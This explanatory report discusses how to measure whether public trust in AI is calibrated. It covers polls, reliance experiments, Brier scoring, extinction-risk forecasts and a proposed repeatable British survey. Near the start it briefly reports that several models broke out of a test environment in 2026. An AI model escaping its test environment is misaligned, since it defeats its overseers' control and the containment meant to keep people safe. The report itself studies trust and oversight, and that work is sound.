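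In Lee and See's account, trust in a machine rests on its performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). To judge the risk of catastrophe, people would have to rely mostly on process and purpose. They would need to know whether researchers can explain a model's behaviour, whether its safeguards hold under attack, and whether its maker would delay a profitable product that failed a safety test. Good performance on ordinary tasks is weak evidence on these questions, because a system can be excellent at writing software and still behave dangerously when it has more power.

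People can at least be calibrated about events that come earlier and happen more often. Someone could estimate the chance that a company will keep a safety commitment next year, or that a model will break out of a test environment again, as several did in 2026. If they are calibrated, about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance will happen over many forecasts. A good record wouldn't prove that their estimate of extinction risk was right, but a bad one would be a reason to doubt it.

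The public's estimates of extinction risk from AI should also respond to evidence, rising if safeguards fail in tests and falling if they hold. This responsiveness is closer to resolution than to calibration because it concerns changes in trust, and nobody knows the correct level of trust.

The threshold formula can show when a disagreement about the level of risk doesn't affect a decision. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability given for extinction caused by AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. If building advanced AI were a simple bet, it would be worthwhile only if extinction would be less than about 262 times as bad as success would be good on the first estimate (0.9962 / 0.0038), or about 32 times on the second (0.97 / 0.03). A person who thinks it would be a thousand times as bad should refuse the bet on either estimate. The real choice isn't that simple,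 because governments and companies can also build more slowly or reduce the risk first.

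## How could calibrated trust be measured?

To measure calibrated trust, researchers have to compare how well people expect a particular AI system to do a task with how well it does that task. Trust polls don't make this comparison. Experiments come closer, but most use narrow tasks and paid participants. No national survey seems to measure both expectations and performance.

### What trust polls capture

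In a December 2025 YouGov survey of British adults, 28% trusted AI at least somewhat for information and recommendations, and 42% distrusted it. YouGov reported in its summary that 18% trusted it to make decisions or take actions, but the detailed answers add up to only 14% (1% "a lot" and 13% "somewhat"). When asked what they would never trust AI to do, 72% chose acting on their behalf without approval for each action.

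Another British survey, from three months earlier, had very different results. The Independent reports that the consumer organisation Which? surveyed 4,189 adults and found that around half trusted information from AI search engines to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did two-thirds of frequent users. YouGov asked about AI in general and offered a neutral answer, which 26% chose, so much of the gap may come from the wording.

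American polls have asked about particular uses of AI and about the people who lead AI companies. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report that 60% of US adults were uncomfortable and 30% comfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment. Openness depended heavily on the task. While 78% were open to AI translating for a patient, with or without human review, only 5% would let it decide insurance claims alone. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

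The largest international study comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of people across 47 countries were willing to trust AI systems. The figure was 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* gives the sample as over 48,000 people, surveyed from November 2024. The team defined trusting AI as including relying on its output and sharing information with it. Someone who thinks a chatbot is accurate but won't give it their medical history could therefore count as distrustful.

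None of these figures shows whether people trust AI too much or too little. Suppose everyone believes that a chatbot answers 85% of questions correctly. People who require at least 80% accuracy will say they trust it, and people who require at least 90% will say they don't. A poll that finds 28% trust would then measure how many people accept 85% accuracy. The result would be the same if the chatbot's actual accuracy were 60% or 99%.

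People may also be uncomfortable with AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes an analysis of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Patients often want a human doctor even when AI is better at spotting skin cancer, because they feel a doctor will consider their circumstances.

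Polls are still useful for tracking trust in companies and regulators, which have no accuracy scores. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 US survey that measured trust in government, AI companies and AI technology separately. This showed a difference that a single trust score would have hidden. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support regulation, while people who trusted the companies or the technology more were less likely to support it.

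### Watching what people do with advice

In the usual reliance experiment, a person answers a question, sees an AI system's advice and then gives a final answer. On the simplest definition, over-reliance is accepting wrong advice and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition that excludes questions where the person's first answer already matched the advice.

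Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions:

| First answer | AI's advice | Questions | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Right on all 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches on 18, stays wrong on 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Stays right on 6, switches on 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Wrong on all 10 |

On the simple definition, the rates are

over-reliance = (4 + 10) / 20 = 70%

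under-reliance = 12 / 80 = 15%

and on the strict one they are

over-reliance = 4 / 10 = 40%

under-reliance = 12 / 30 = 40%

The same behaviour looks like serious over-reliance under the first definition and an even mix of errors under the second. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used the simple definition and ten used the strict one.

The person gets 74 answers right, compared with 60 on their own and 80 for the AI. Copying every AI answer would have given a better score, despite an over-reliance rate of 100% on both definitions. Lowering that rate doesn't help if people do it by rejecting good advice.

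Recent experiments suggest that people are poor at telling right advice from wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, which they had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others. In the first study, people who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access to it also raised people's confidence by nearly 12 points, although about half its answers were wrong.

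In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced, giving them AI advice that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each.

| Experiment | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
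|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, people who consulted the chatbot | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| Mishra and colleagues, verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points |
| Mishra and colleagues, separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points |

The difference in the last column, a behavioural version of resolution, hardly varies between groups, even though some followed the advice much more often than others. The extra detail in the car experiment made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. This raised their accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always following its advice.

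Neither experiment recorded a first answer, so the figures include people who would have given the same answer anyway. This matters a lot for the puzzles, because people without a chatbot got 54% of them wrong. A participant whose own chatbot usually solves such puzzles would also have had good reason to trust this one. The experiment shows that people rarely catch planted errors, but it doesn't show that they trust chatbots too much in daily life.

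In other settings people made far fewer mistakes. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help. When teams were right at first, AI misled them only 1.7% of the time, and they missed 3.9% of the chances to be helped. The rate at which AI misled them rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer. These results vary too much for a single rate to describe how much "the public" over-relies on AI.

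Older research disagreed about whether people underuse algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it had outperformed a human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains, their measure was how far people shift towards the advice:

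weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 70, sees advice of 90 and settles on 80 has moved halfway toward the advice, which gives a weight of advice of 0.5. Findings that people welcome algorithmic advice are compatible with findings that they avoid it, since seeing an algorithm fail could put off people who would otherwise have welcomed its advice. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which combined results from 76,142 participants, found a small average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation and attributed some of the resistance to how researchers study it.

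One such problem is using imaginary AI. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw argues that showing people a supposed AI answer differs from letting them decide whether to consult a real assistant. With a real assistant, researchers can also record whether people check its answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment on medical questions in which people with access to AI checked facts less often and performed worse.

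### Asking for an error rate

A survey can measure trust without using the word, for example by asking, "If ChatGPT answered 100 questions about consumer rights, how many answers would be right?" Researchers can then ask ChatGPT questions about consumer rights and have specialists mark the answers. The public's estimate minus ChatGPT's actual score gives the bias in the public's trust.

Some experiments already measure trust by asking people to estimate an AI system's accuracy. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, members of the public filled in trust scales and estimated the accuracy of a system that detects skin cancer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) asked people how likely individual chatbot answers were to be correct. They mostly overestimated this on multiple-choice questions. Developers have since replaced those models, so people may now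 underestimate chatbots' accuracy.

The Brier score is a standard way to mark such estimates. If p is the probability a person gives to an answer being right, and o is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then

Brier score = (p − o)²

and lower is better. Popular Science's *Study* describes research which found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, were correct and well sourced about nine times in ten. Someone who gives every summary a 70% chance of being right scores 0.09 on each good one and 0.49 on each bad one, so their average is

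0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.13

Someone who says 90% averages 0.09, and someone who says 99% averages about 0.098. Saying what one really believes is always the best strategy, because if r is the true rate, the expected score is

r(1 − r) + (p − r)²

and only the second part depends on the answer. A person can do better still by telling summaries apart. Suppose half the searches are easy and Google gets them all right, while it gets 80% of the hard ones right. Someone who says 100% for the easy searches and 80% for the hard ones averages 0.08.

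People can't reliably make these estimates from personal experience. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that one in nine daily users said they had never encountered a hallucination (an invented or incorrect answer). If a tool were wrong 10% of the time, it would have about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of getting 50 answers in a row right. Some of these users probably ask easier questions, but others must have seen errors without noticing.

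Published test scores can't always replace a proper error rate. The consumer group Which? put 40 consumer questions to each of six AI tools. TechRound reports scores from 71% for Perplexity to 55% for Meta AI, with ChatGPT at 64%. But each score combines accuracy with clarity, relevance, usefulness and ethical responsibility. A person who expects ChatGPT to be right 80% of the time isn't necessarily overestimating it by 16 points, because a correct but badly explained answer would also have lost marks.

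### Substitutes for risks without a track record

Researchers can't measure an error rate for predictions of extinction, so they would need substitutes. One is to score people on forecasts that resolve within a year or so, as LEAP does with its panel. Good scores would show that someone follows the field and doesn't exaggerate, but they wouldn't show that the person can judge the risk of extinction. The same is true of superforecasters' scores.

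Telling good forecasters from bad ones also takes a long time when the events are rare. Suppose a type of accident has a 1% chance of happening on each of 30 occasions. One person correctly says 1% each time, and another says 5%. The better forecaster gains 0.0024 on every occasion without an accident but loses 0.0776 if one happens, which is more than the other 29 occasions can make up. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, so the worse forecaster would win about a quarter of the time.

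A second substitute is consistency. A survey could ask each person for the chance of extinction as a percentage and later as odds, since the format can strongly affect the answers. It could also check whether anyone thinks extinction by 2050 is more likely than extinction by 2100. Wildly inconsistent answers are a good reason not to take either number literally. Consistent answers prove much less, because a person who says zero every time passes every check, and others may remember what they said before.

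The third measure is distance from the range of expert views. The expert medians in the four surveys compared earlier run from 0.38% to 25%. Someone who says 40% is outside this range by a factor of two in odds, since 40% is odds of 2 to 3 and 25% is odds of 1 to 3. But the odds at the top of the range are about 87 times those at the bottom, so a person could easily pass by guessing. The experts could also all be wrong, and adding or removing one group would change who passes. Because this measure rewards agreement with experts, it is better suited to testing whether the public follows them than whether its trust is calibrated.

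A survey should report the three substitutes separately because each fails in a different way. Averaging them would give a high score to someone who was consistent and close to the experts but had forecast badly.

### A survey that could be repeated

Britain already has a suitable sampling method. For its first annual public engagement survey, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) wrote to 83,694 randomly chosen addresses and received 30,698 usable responses. People could answer online or on paper, which matters because only 18% of those aged 75 to 84 had recently used generative AI, and an online panel would miss many of the others. In the survey, 74% of adults were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate, but DSIT didn't ask how often they thought this happened.

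A calibration survey could add the following parts:

| Part | Who takes part | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy of named systems at specific tasks | Everyone | Gap between belief and test results |
| Trust in AI companies and regulators | Everyone | Trust that accuracy can't explain |
| Questions answered with a live AI assistant | A random group of online respondents | Over-reliance, under-reliance and checking |
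| Forecasts for the next 12 months | Everyone | Brier scores a year later |
| Chance of catastrophe, in two formats | Everyone, in random order | Consistency and distance from experts |

The survey should name systems that people use. According to Which?, 47% of British adults had used ChatGPT to search for information by September 2025, 22% had used Gemini, 21% Copilot and 18% Meta AI. The tasks should differ in difficulty, or the survey couldn't measure resolution. They could include summarising a letter, answering a question about tenants' rights and working out a tax bill. Specialists would mark the answers without knowing which system wrote each one.

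Half the respondents would estimate how many answers in 100 are right, and the other half how many are wrong. If the first group says 80 right and the second says 35 wrong, which implies 65 right, the wording accounts for 15 points and the organisers should report a range. Another random group could rate an unnamed "AI chatbot" to show how much trust depends on the brand.

AI researchers and people who know the tasks, such as housing lawyers and accountants, would answer the same questions in the same weeks. The organisers could then compare both groups' estimates with the test results.

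The organisers would need many more test questions than Which? used. For a system that is right 90% of the time, the margin of error with 40 questions is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 40) ≈ 9 percentage points

and it takes about 900 questions to bring this down to two points. With thousands of respondents, the public's average estimate would be more precise than that, so the testing would need a large part of the budget.

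### Obstacles

The biggest problem is that AI systems change faster than surveys can track them. DSIT's fieldwork ran from November to March, long enough for a company to replace the model behind its chatbot. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time in one year and 92% in the next, while the public's estimate rises from 80% to 84%. Trust has risen, but the public's estimate has gone from exactly right to eight points too low. The organisers would have to test the systems during the same few weeks as the interviews and publish both the measured accuracy and the public's estimate, so that readers could see which had changed. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) similarly warns that its answers reflect one moment in a rapidly changing field.

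Test questions also differ from ordinary use, where people choose what to ask, add details and follow up on odd answers. Someone who mostly asks for recipes might say that ChatGPT is right 97% of the time, but it might score only 85% on a test about tax and law. The survey would then record 12 points of overtrust, even if the person's estimate was right for their own questions. Showing respondents a few of the test questions before they estimate its accuracy would help. Volunteers could also donate their real questions with personal details removed, although people willing to do this may use AI differently from everyone else.

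The live part of the survey raises an ethical problem. Researchers learn most about over-reliance by planting errors, but a participant might remember a false claim about medicine or benefits after the study ends. Using the system's own mistakes would avoid deliberate deception, but researchers would still need to correct them at the end. A system that is right 95% of the time would average only one error per 20 questions, so researchers would need many more participants to estimate how often people accept wrong advice.

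Finally, companies could train their systems on the test questions once these became public. Researchers could keep some questions secret and reuse them each year to make the results comparable over time, but the companies would see those questions whenever the test was run through their ordinary services. The researchers would need the companies to agree not to store the questions, or would have to replace them each year and check that the new ones were equally hard.
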